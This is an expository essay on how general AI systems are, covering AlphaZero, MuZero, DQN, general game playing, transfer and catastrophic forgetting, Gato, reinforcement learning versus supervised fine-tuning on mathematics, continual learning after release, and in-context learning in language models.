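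As usual in reinforcement learning, training did not change how these programs scored a finished game. AlphaGo Zero had a version of the higher-level test that Shannon imagined. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won by a margin of more than 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continually, but it still measured success by the result of the game. The value v is a stand-in for winning, as Shannon's formula was, but the training procedure corrects v against real results. Deep Blue's designers had to make such corrections themselves.

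Learning by playing would also make it easier to reverse a program's aim. To get a chess program to play to lose, engineers could presumably swap the scores for a win and a loss and retrain it, without having to work out what a promising position looks like in the new game. They would still have to make the swap themselves, and the old weights would be of little use for the new aim.

### Three games and three networks

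DeepMind used the same network design, search and settings for all three games, except that it scaled some random noise to the typical number of legal moves in each. Training took only hours because it ran on about 5,000 of Google's specialized chips.

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
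| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs of the older type, with evaluations that people had built and tuned. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000.

Each game's row describes a different player, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), an overview of reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The chess network could not accept a Go position as input without new code. Its input was 119 grids, which recorded where each type of piece stood over the last eight positions, along with facts such as whether castling was still legal. The Go network's input was 17 grids of a different size. The chess network's output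 assigned probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves, and the Go network's to 362.

"AlphaZero" can refer to an algorithm or to an agent trained with it. The algorithm consists of the network design, the search and the training rule, and it was used for three games. Training sets the weights of each agent, and each agent played only one game. Claims that AlphaZero was general are therefore true only of the algorithm, and may not hold beyond games of this type.

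On the strict reading of "redesign", which includes retraining, AlphaZero was as domain-specific as Deep Blue. It was more general on the loose reading, but people still had to do some engineering. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge that would have to be replaced for the program to learn another game: the rules, the scoring method, the 19 by 19 input and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. For chess and shogi, engineers supplied new rules and encodings and removed the code that exploited Go's symmetry. They also changed the objective from maximizing the probability of winning, which is all that matters in a game without draws, to maximizing the expected result, with a draw counting as zero.

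### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero learned how to play well, but its programmers told it the rules, and its search relied on them to work out which moves were legal, what position each move led to and whether the game was over. MuZero learned substitutes for all of these. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three parts, which DeepMind trained together:

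- The representation function turns recent positions, or recent images from a video game, into a set of numbers that serves as the program's internal state.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

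After the first step, the search uses only internal states. Training requires these states to produce accurate predictions, but they don't have to resemble a board. The loss covers the current position and the next five moves, with an extra term for errors in predicted reward.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. DeepMind also trained it on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, and it beat the previous best method in 42 of them. In Go, its learned model still worked well when the search ran for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, more search helped much less, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

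The claim by Schrittwieser and colleagues that MuZero had no knowledge of the rules is true of its search but not of the whole set-up. Ordinary game software ran each game, supplied the legal moves in the current position and reported the result or the points. The engineers also used their own knowledge of chess when they lengthened the chess network's input from the last 8 positions to the last 100, because it could not predict draws correctly without a longer history. The reward defined winning, so MuZero did not have to discover what winning was.

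### One design for 49 video games

DeepMind had already shown the same pattern in 2015 with an agent called DQN (deep Q-network). *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how it learned 49 Atari games, including boxing, car racing and shooting games. Its inputs were the screen image, the score and the available actions. The network estimated the future score each action would lead to, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate. It learned from a random sample of stored past experience as well as from what had just happened, and it did much worse when the researchers turned off its use of stored experience.

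DQN did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. To compare it with people, DeepMind used the formula

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

where the human was a professional games tester and the random score came from pressing buttons at random. If random play scores 100 points and the tester scores 1,100, an agent with 850 points gets 75%. DQN exceeded 75% in more than half of the games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall.

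DQN used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, but it started each game with fresh weights. The result was 49 separate agents, so one that had mastered *Breakout* had learned nothing about boxing. On the loose reading, DQN is still a better example than AlphaZero of a system that needs no redesign, because the engineers only had to connect a different game and start the training, without writing a new encoding or a new set of rules.

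| Program | Human games | Rules | Encoding of the game | Reward | What a new game required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | 30 million moves | Supplied | Board, plus features chosen by people | Win or loss | Played only Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Supplied | Stones on the board | Win or loss | Played only Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Supplied | Written for each game | Win, draw or loss | New rules and encoding; all weights retrained |
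| MuZero (2019) | None | Legal moves in the current position only | Written for each board game; screen images for Atari | Result or points | New encoding for a board game; all weights retrained |
| DQN (2015) | None | List of available actions only | Screen images | Points | All weights retrained |

### Programs that read the rules before a match

Ten years before DQN, researchers had begun to build programs that could switch games without engineers retraining them. In 2005 Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started an annual competition in general game playing, in which the programs do not know what game they will play until the match begins. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reviews its first eight years. The organizers favored variants of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards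 at once.

At the start of a match, a central program sends each player its role, a complete description of the game and two time limits, one for the period before play begins and one for each move. From then on, no human may help. The description consists of logical statements that define the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, when the game ends and how much each outcome is worth to each player. The description of tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines, and that of chess takes several hundred.

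In tic-tac-toe, for example, the description may state that the player with the X's gets 100 points for a line of three X's, 0 for a line of three O's, and 50 if the board fills up with no line. A program can apply these rules to any position to work out whether the game is over and what its score is, then look for moves that lead to high scores. If the organizers swapped the 100 and the 0, the same program would try to make its opponent complete a line. A general game player would need only a new description to reverse its aim this way, whereas AlphaZero would have needed another training run.

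The program still has not chosen a goal. Its programmers programmed it to find the value that the game description assigns to its role and make that value as high as possible. The organizers decide what earns 100 points, and the program has no way to prefer another outcome or decline the game. Like the chess professional who takes a job sorting letters, it has a new task and a new standard of success but the same higher-level objective.

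A program can read the goal correctly and still play badly, because when the end of the game is too far away to calculate, it must find its own substitute for winning. Cluneplayer, which won the first competition, played practice games before each match to decide how much weight to give general rules of thumb, such as having many moves available or leaving the opponent with few. In the final of the second competition, it gave heavy weight to restricting its opponent's moves. The game was a version of checkers in which some moves are compulsory, and the best way Cluneplayer found to restrict its opponent was to sacrifice its own pieces.

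The biggest improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's board-game programs later combined with neural networks. A program plays many partly random games to the end and averages the results. Since the game's description specifies the value of each ending, nobody has to define in advance what makes a position good. CadiaPlayer used this method to win the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and also beat a human opponent in an exhibition match in 2012.

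When Yampolskiy proposed his test in 2013, people could already move some programs from one game to another without redesigning them. Whether these programs passed the test depends on how broadly "domain" is defined. If each game counts as a domain, they passed. But they could play only finite games with full information about the state of play, and somebody had to describe each game in one particular language. They could not sort mail unless somebody described mail sorting as such a game. Genesereth and Björnsson argue that many real problems can take this form, but they acknowledge that the technology had not yet found widespread use outside the competition.

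They also imagined a "really general" program that would receive only sensors, means of acting and a meter to maximize, but they did not expect anyone to work on it soon. Two years later DQN did something similar on a small scale, with a screen, a joystick and a score, though it needed a long training run for each game.

### The argument over general-purpose learning

Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of challenging tasks from pixels alone. The AlphaZero paper similarly called its method a general-purpose algorithm that started *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. Its best evidence was that the algorithm beat the best chess and shogi programs, even though its network was better suited to Go than to chess. DeepMind had based the network on convolution, which looks for the same local patterns all over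 the board. Go's rules are the same everywhere and depend on neighbouring points, whereas in chess pawns move differently from different rows and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The results suggest that the algorithm's success did not depend on the network's fit with Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials.

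Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, thought that the blank-slate claim was overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the abilities of any person or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only minimal a. AlphaZero had a good deal of all three. Its programmers built in the tree search, the convolution, the layout of the board and the rules, and people decided to exploit symmetry in Go but not in chess. Marcus pointed out that DQN was much closer to a blank slate, since it had no built-in rules, tree search or game-specific encoding. He suspected that it would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaZero was strong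 partly because of what people had built into it.

Marcus believes that people are born with plenty of built-in structure and that AI needs more of it, but he objected that AlphaZero's structure was too specific because it tied each trained system to one version of one game. Someone who knows Go can say whether the board is symmetrical, find a move that deliberately loses territory, or play on a board of another size. AlphaZero could do none of these without new work, and Marcus thought it might need retraining from scratch to play on a different board or to play to lose. It also could not learn the rules of a new game, which people can do quickly.

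These criticisms are right about the trained agents, and DeepMind's own list of what a new game would require supports them. They are less damaging to the claim about the algorithm, which never depended on one network playing several games. But Marcus did address the algorithm, predicting that a single system for both Atari games and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero had. MuZero, which appeared less than two years later, partly supports his prediction. It needed less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, because its search did not use the game's rules, but it kept the tree search and added machinery for learning a model of the game. It also went beyond the two-player games to which Marcus thought AlphaZero's methods might be limited, although its designers did not address games with hidden information, such as poker, and left chance events for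 later work.

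## Carrying trained weights over to another task

AlphaZero, MuZero and DQN began each new game with random weights, so nothing they had learned in one game could help with the next. People rarely start from nothing. A chess player who takes up shogi, for example, already knows how to look ahead and protect a king. *Transfer* is the effect that learning one task has on learning or performing another, and it is negative when the first task makes learning or performance on the second worse. With neural networks, the usual method is to start training on the new task with the weights learned on the old one.

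### Measuring the benefit

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list the common measures. Each compares a learner that has already trained on another task with one that starts from scratch:

- The head start, or jumpstart, is the difference in performance before either has trained on the new task.
- The final level, or asymptotic performance, is how well each does once more training no longer helps.
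- The time to threshold is how much training each needs to reach a chosen score.
- The total reward is everything a learner earns during training, which is the area under its learning curve.

These measures can give different results. A pretrained agent may start well ahead of one trained from scratch but finish no better, and the time to threshold depends on the score researchers choose as the threshold.

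Suppose an agent needs 1,000,000 steps of practice to reach a given score in a new game from scratch, but only 400,000 if it has already trained on another game. Transfer saves 600,000 steps, or 60%. But if training on the earlier game took 2,000,000 steps, the total is 2,400,000, which is 2.4 times as many as learning the new game directly. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls a saving weak transfer if it leaves out the steps spent on the earlier game, and strong transfer if it includes them. Pretraining is therefore slower if the agent needs to learn only one new game, but it has to be done only once. If the same weights save 600,000 steps on every new game, pretraining saves steps overall from the fourth new game onward, when the total is 3,600,000 steps instead of 4,000,000.

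Most of the methods that Taylor and Stone surveyed ignored the time spent training on the earlier task, even though they relied on a person to choose that task. A fully autonomous agent would have to choose a useful earlier task, work out how it relates to the new one, and transfer what it had learned. No method at the time could reliably do all three.

### From one board game to another

AlphaZero's chess network could not take a Go position as input. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in programs of the same type by using networks that are convolutional all the way to the output, so the same weights work on a board of any size.

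The researchers also had to match the inputs and outputs of different games. They used Ludii, a system that describes over 500 games in one format and represents each position as a stack of grids. One grid might show where the first player's pieces are, and another where the last move ended. Software copied the weights for each grid to the grid with the same meaning in the new game. It matched pieces by name where possible, and otherwise by comparing their written rules. Grids with no counterpart got untrained weights.

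Moves were harder to match. One output grid can represent every ordinary move in a game such as Go, where players only place pieces. For games such as chess, where pieces move, Ludii adds 49 grids for different directions and distances. To transfer a network from a placement game to a movement game, the software copied the single grid's weights to all the movement grids. It had almost no useful weights to copy in the other direction.

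Soemers and colleagues trained each network for 20 hours on one game, moved it to another, and played it against a network that had trained for 20 hours on the second game. They then gave the transferred network 20 more hours of training on the second game and repeated the match. A score of 50% means the two networks were equally strong.

| First game | Second game | Wins with no further training | Wins after 20 more hours |
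|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 9×9 | 0% | 48% |
| Minishogi (5×5) | Shogi (9×9) | 97% | 87% |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Connect6 (six in a row) | 37% | 95% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex with the winning condition reversed, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Networks trained on small boards often did very well on large ones without further training. This was partly because games on large boards take longer, so opponents trained on them completed fewer rounds of training in 20 hours. Transfer between games with different rules usually failed without further training, though shogi was an exception.

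The results after fine-tuning also call for some caution. The transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in all and their opponents for 20, so the results measure weak transfer. Some transferred networks also had more weights than their opponents. A network first trained on Squava, a four-in-a-row game, won 94% of its Connect6 games after fine-tuning, but only 41% when the researchers made the two networks the same size.

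Reversed Hex, in which players try to avoid connecting their sides, tests a change of objective. A network that started with weights trained to win regular Hex lost every game at first, but after 20 hours of training on the reversed game, it beat a network trained only on that game. Marcus suspected that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch to play to lose, but a similar program did better here by keeping its old weights. The benefit was not reliable, since a network transferred from the 19×19 board won only 3% of its games in the same test.

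Training first on Diagonal Hex, which counts only diagonal connections, did the clearest harm. Several networks trained this way still lost nearly every game of ordinary Hex after fine-tuning. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connecting may be too different, and that the networks' estimates of who was winning may have started out badly wrong, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. Yet a network trained on the 7×7 diagonal board won 99% of its games of ordinary Hex on a 13×13 board. The similarity between two games was therefore a poor predictor of whether training on one would help with the other.

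### Forgetting the first task

Those matches tested only the new game. Training on a second task often destroys a network's skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that training on task B changes whatever weights improve performance on B, including ones that task A depends on. B's objective doesn't penalize losing skill at A. Training on examples of both tasks together avoids the problem, but someone has to keep the old examples, and their number grows with every task.

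Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, B. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on the old task, A. Fᵢ, taken from the Fisher information, estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight. The constant λ sets how much task A matters overall. With λ at 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if Fᵢ is 10 and 0.0125 if Fᵢ is 0.1, so training is discouraged most from changing the weights that task A needs most. The method relies on large networks having many good solutions to task B, some of them close to the solution for task A.

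Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on ten Atari games, which a DQN agent played in random order with returns to earlier games. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or above. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10 because the agent never retained more than one game. With EWC, it learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Besides EWC, the agent had a component that identified the current game, a separate memory of recent play for each game, and a few weights reserved for each game. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, notes that the original derivation of EWC's penalty covers only two tasks and that its suitability for longer sequences is disputed.

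Progressive networks prevent forgetting altogether. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, freeze the network after the first task and add a new one, called a column, for each task that follows. Layer i of column k computes

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f( Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ Uᵢ⁽ᵏ:ʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾ )

The first term is the input from the layer below, with weights W. The second adds input from the corresponding layers of all earlier columns, through side connections with weights U. The function f sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts only the new column and its side connections, so the network can use old features for the new task without altering them.

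Rusu and colleagues measured transfer by total reward, with training from scratch as 100%. On altered versions of the game Pong, such as one with the screen flipped, progressive networks with two columns averaged 209%, against 181% for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Across assorted Atari games, the two methods performed about equally, at 132% and 133%. Retraining only the output layer, a standard shortcut in image recognition, gave 35% on Pong and 41% on Atari, so reusing the old weights this way was worse than training from scratch. However, a progressive network grows with every task, and someone has to specify the current task so that the network uses the right column.

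### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), using a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The tasks stay about equally hard, so falling scores mean that the network is learning less well. Standard networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did no better than a linear network, which has no intermediate processing.

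In a second experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first its earlier training helped, making it more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same images. After about 40 kinds the earlier training began to reduce its accuracy, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than the retrained network.

The researchers also trained a simulated ant to walk, using a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps.

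Many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost any input. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each training step. It preserved the ability to learn in all three settings. They conclude that sustained learning needs a random component. Their results are less clear-cut, because an ordinary penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept performance improving for at least 5,000 of the photograph tasks. They did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much.

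### One network for hundreds of tasks

Learning tasks in sequence causes a lot of trouble, so an alternative is to learn them all at once. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Gato converts everything into tokens, the numbered units that language models process. A token may stand for a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a button press or the force on a robot's joint. The network learned to predict the next token of text or action in a huge set of examples, most of which came from specialist agents that had each mastered one task by reinforcement learning. To indicate the task, the researchers normally put a successful demonstration at the start of Gato's input. Gato was trained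 to predict what the specialist did next, not to win a game or build a tower. This training objective was the same for every game and robot, so switching from Atari to blocks changed Gato's task but not that objective.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist 100%. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, while a version that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari did better than humans in 44. Sharing one network with so many other tasks seems to have weakened Gato's Atari play, though a larger network might have avoided this. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents with bodies, likewise concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared design.

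Other projects tested how well such a network learns new tasks. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) trained one network on many Atari games and then fine-tuned it on games it had not seen. *RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to robot arms. Its agent learned 240 tasks together and 13 more by fine-tuning, with 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each real-world task. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration, pooled data from 22 kinds of robot and reported positive transfer between them.

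More recent generalist agents start from a language model that can also process images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted one to robot control, navigation, video games and computer interfaces. The resulting agent picked up objects in 83% of attempts in simulated rooms it had not seen, a higher rate than a specialist that had access to the exact state of the simulation. Across many tests it beat or came close to specialist systems. *OmniActor* (2025) describes several similar agents that handle both screens and robots. These projects begin with weights that already encode much about language and images. Pretraining those weights takes a lot of computation, which is justified when many tasks use them, as they do here.

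### What mathematics teaches a language model

Developers usually train language models further after pretraining, often on mathematics because a program can check the answers. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is right.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two by training the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model supplied the worked solutions. The table gives scores out of 100.

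| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

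Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning improved the model's mathematics about equally. Reinforcement learning also raised its programming score by 11 points and left instruction-following intact, while supervised fine-tuning made both worse. A comparison of more than 20 published models found a similar difference. Some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning, however. The starting model had not been trained to answer questions, so its jump in planning from 11 to over 65 with either method may partly come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

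Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on a group of tests by its average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplying by 100. For tests that involve little reasoning, this index was +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after supervised fine-tuning. The index can be misleading when a model barely improves in mathematics, because the divisor is then very small. This is largely why a second supervised model, which imitated shorter solutions, scored 741.5 on other kinds of reasoning, about nine times the figure for reinforcement learning.

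They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning working on answers the model already tends to give, which changes the model less. The model's output probabilities did shift less than under supervised fine-tuning, but a measure of change in its internal states fits this explanation less well. On tests that involve little reasoning, where the two methods' results differed most, the internal shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for the supervised model in the table.

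In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller change than a move to another task, changing the rules within a task. Their model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, a jack, queen or king counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

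The instructions stated the new rule each time, so supervised training had damaged the model's ability to switch to a slightly different task described in its input. However, the comparison was not quite between two pure methods, because Chu and colleagues also gave the model some supervised fine-tuning before every reinforcement learning run. The model needed this to produce answers in a stable format.

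Later work suggests that the choice of training examples matters as well as the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions can sometimes reason better than models trained by reinforcement learning, and it tries to close the remaining gap by filtering the training data. The evidence so far supports the fairly modest claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve some other abilities and harms others less than imitation often does.

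### Learning after release

Developers normally do all this training before release and then freeze the weights. Dohare and colleagues note that the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data is to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. A released model can still learn a task from its input.

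The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued in March 2026 that this leaves people to do the real work of adaptation, because they collect the data, design the training and rebuild the model when it fails. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, the three propose a controller that would decide when a system should learn by observing and when by acting.

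Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to let models keep learning. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, see it as a major obstacle to general AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Later research has made progress but has not got that far. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models twenty facts one after another and tested how well they retained each one after later updates. Sometimes a model stopped using a fact in its answers even though its probabilities still showed traces of it, so a failure to use a fact does not always mean that the information is gone.

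*A Deafening Silence* (October 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the output weights for tokens that rarely occur in the new training text. When a model trains further on Korean, for example, many English words are never the right next word, so every training step lowers their scores a little, and a standard part of the training algorithm magnifies these small changes. A one-line change to the algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights. Repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%. Considerable forgetting remained, and the paper describes forgetting as an inevitable result of further training.

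Other groups are studying what a deployed model should learn from. *CLaaS* (2026) updates a model from feedback on its work and replays earlier experience to limit forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several approaches and found that reinforcement learning during use adapted best when facts changed, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. It also found that compressing what the model had already seen into a shorter input made the model more efficient but did little to help it learn new tasks. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Google's Nested Learning, which lets some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thought that this reduced interference with earlier learning but did not solve forgetting.

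Goodhart also pointed out that people trust a model partly because its weights stay the same, so if it worked yesterday, it should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, since every safety review, benchmark result and integration test applies to one particular set of weights. Even if researchers prevented forgetting, an operator would have to retest the model after each update or show that the old tests still applied.

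## Learning a new task without changing the weights

Through in-context learning, a released language model can learn a new task from instructions or examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The learning lasts only as long as that material remains in the input, so a user who starts a new conversation normally has to explain the task again.

AlphaZero's chess network could not learn this way, because the task of winning at chess existed only in its weights. A language model takes the task and the problem together. If θ stands for the weights, the difference is:

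- AlphaZero: move = f_θ(position)
- Language model: answer = f_θ(task, problem)

In the second case, θ can stay the same while the task changes.

### Why training on many tasks has this effect

In-context learning arises from training, not from a component that someone wrote for it. A language model learns to predict each next token in a huge amount of text, which includes many kinds of task, such as translations, quizzes with answers and film reviews with star ratings. To predict well halfway down an English–French word list, the model has to identify from the earlier entries that each English word is followed by its French translation. A quiz needs a different approach, and the same weights must handle every document, so training favours weights that use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest.

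Suppose a user makes up a rule for turning two numbers into one. The user types three examples, (3, 1) gives 7, (2, 5) gives 9 and (4, 4) gives 12, and then asks about (5, 3). Here is how four possible rules fare:

| Possible rule | (3, 1) → 7 | (2, 5) → 9 | (4, 4) → 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the first number and add the second | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Add the numbers, then add 3, 2 and 1 in turn | 7 | 9 | 9 |
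| Multiply the numbers and add 4 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| Add four times the second number to the first | 7 | 22 | 20 |

After one example, all four rules are possible. The second example leaves two, and the third leaves only the first rule, which gives 13 for the new pair. Many stranger rules also fit all three examples, so the model has to favor some rules over others, which it learns to do in training. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, may list and test rules this way in those steps. Older models had to produce the answer in a single pass.

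Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each token can draw on information from earlier tokens through attention. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified a simple circuit that contributes to learning from the prompt. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. These circuits form during a short stage of training in which models also become much better at using earlier text. Applying the made-up rule requires a more elaborate mechanism, because copying alone would not produce 13, which appears in none of the examples.

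### GPT-3 and the number of examples

OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the model, which had 175 billion weights, with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its input, usually 10 to 100. They did not adjust the weights for any task. Three of their tasks show how much the examples could help:

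| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Restore a word with stray characters between its letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so the model had not simply memorized the sums. But the data certainly contained a lot of other arithmetic, and they acknowledged that they could not tell whether the model learned a task from the examples or recognized one from its training. The difference matters for Yampolskiy's test because a model that only recognizes tasks can switch among those it already has but can't add new ones.

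### Learning a task or recognizing one

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) set out the case for recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. On their account, the model behaves as if it were using Bayes' rule to guess which task produced the examples:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

P(task), the probability a model gives a task before seeing any examples, reflects how common the task was in training. If a task never appeared in training, its probability starts at zero, and no number of examples can raise it. In one experiment, small models trained on artificial text generated from a fixed set of hidden patterns picked up those patterns from a prompt but failed on patterns outside the set.

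In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave ordinary language models, including GPT-3, examples with random labels, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy on the real task usually dropped by no more than 5 percentage points. The models apparently used the examples to identify the task as judging reviews, then relied on what they had already learned about reviews.

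Later experiments used tasks that a model could not solve by recognizing them. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that a model had to call good reviews negative to follow them. Small models kept giving the usual labels. The largest followed the examples often enough to score below chance when graded against the usual labels. Large models also did well when the labels were unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured recognition and learning separately on 16 datasets and found that recognition hardly improved with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both.

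The cleanest experiment I know of in this dispute would need one design that does either, depending only on its training.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, and the model had to predict the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its number in the list. When the training set contained few different lists, the model acted as though every new task came from that set. Somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 lists, its behavior changed to something close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any list, including lists outside the training set. The network and the training rule were the same throughout.

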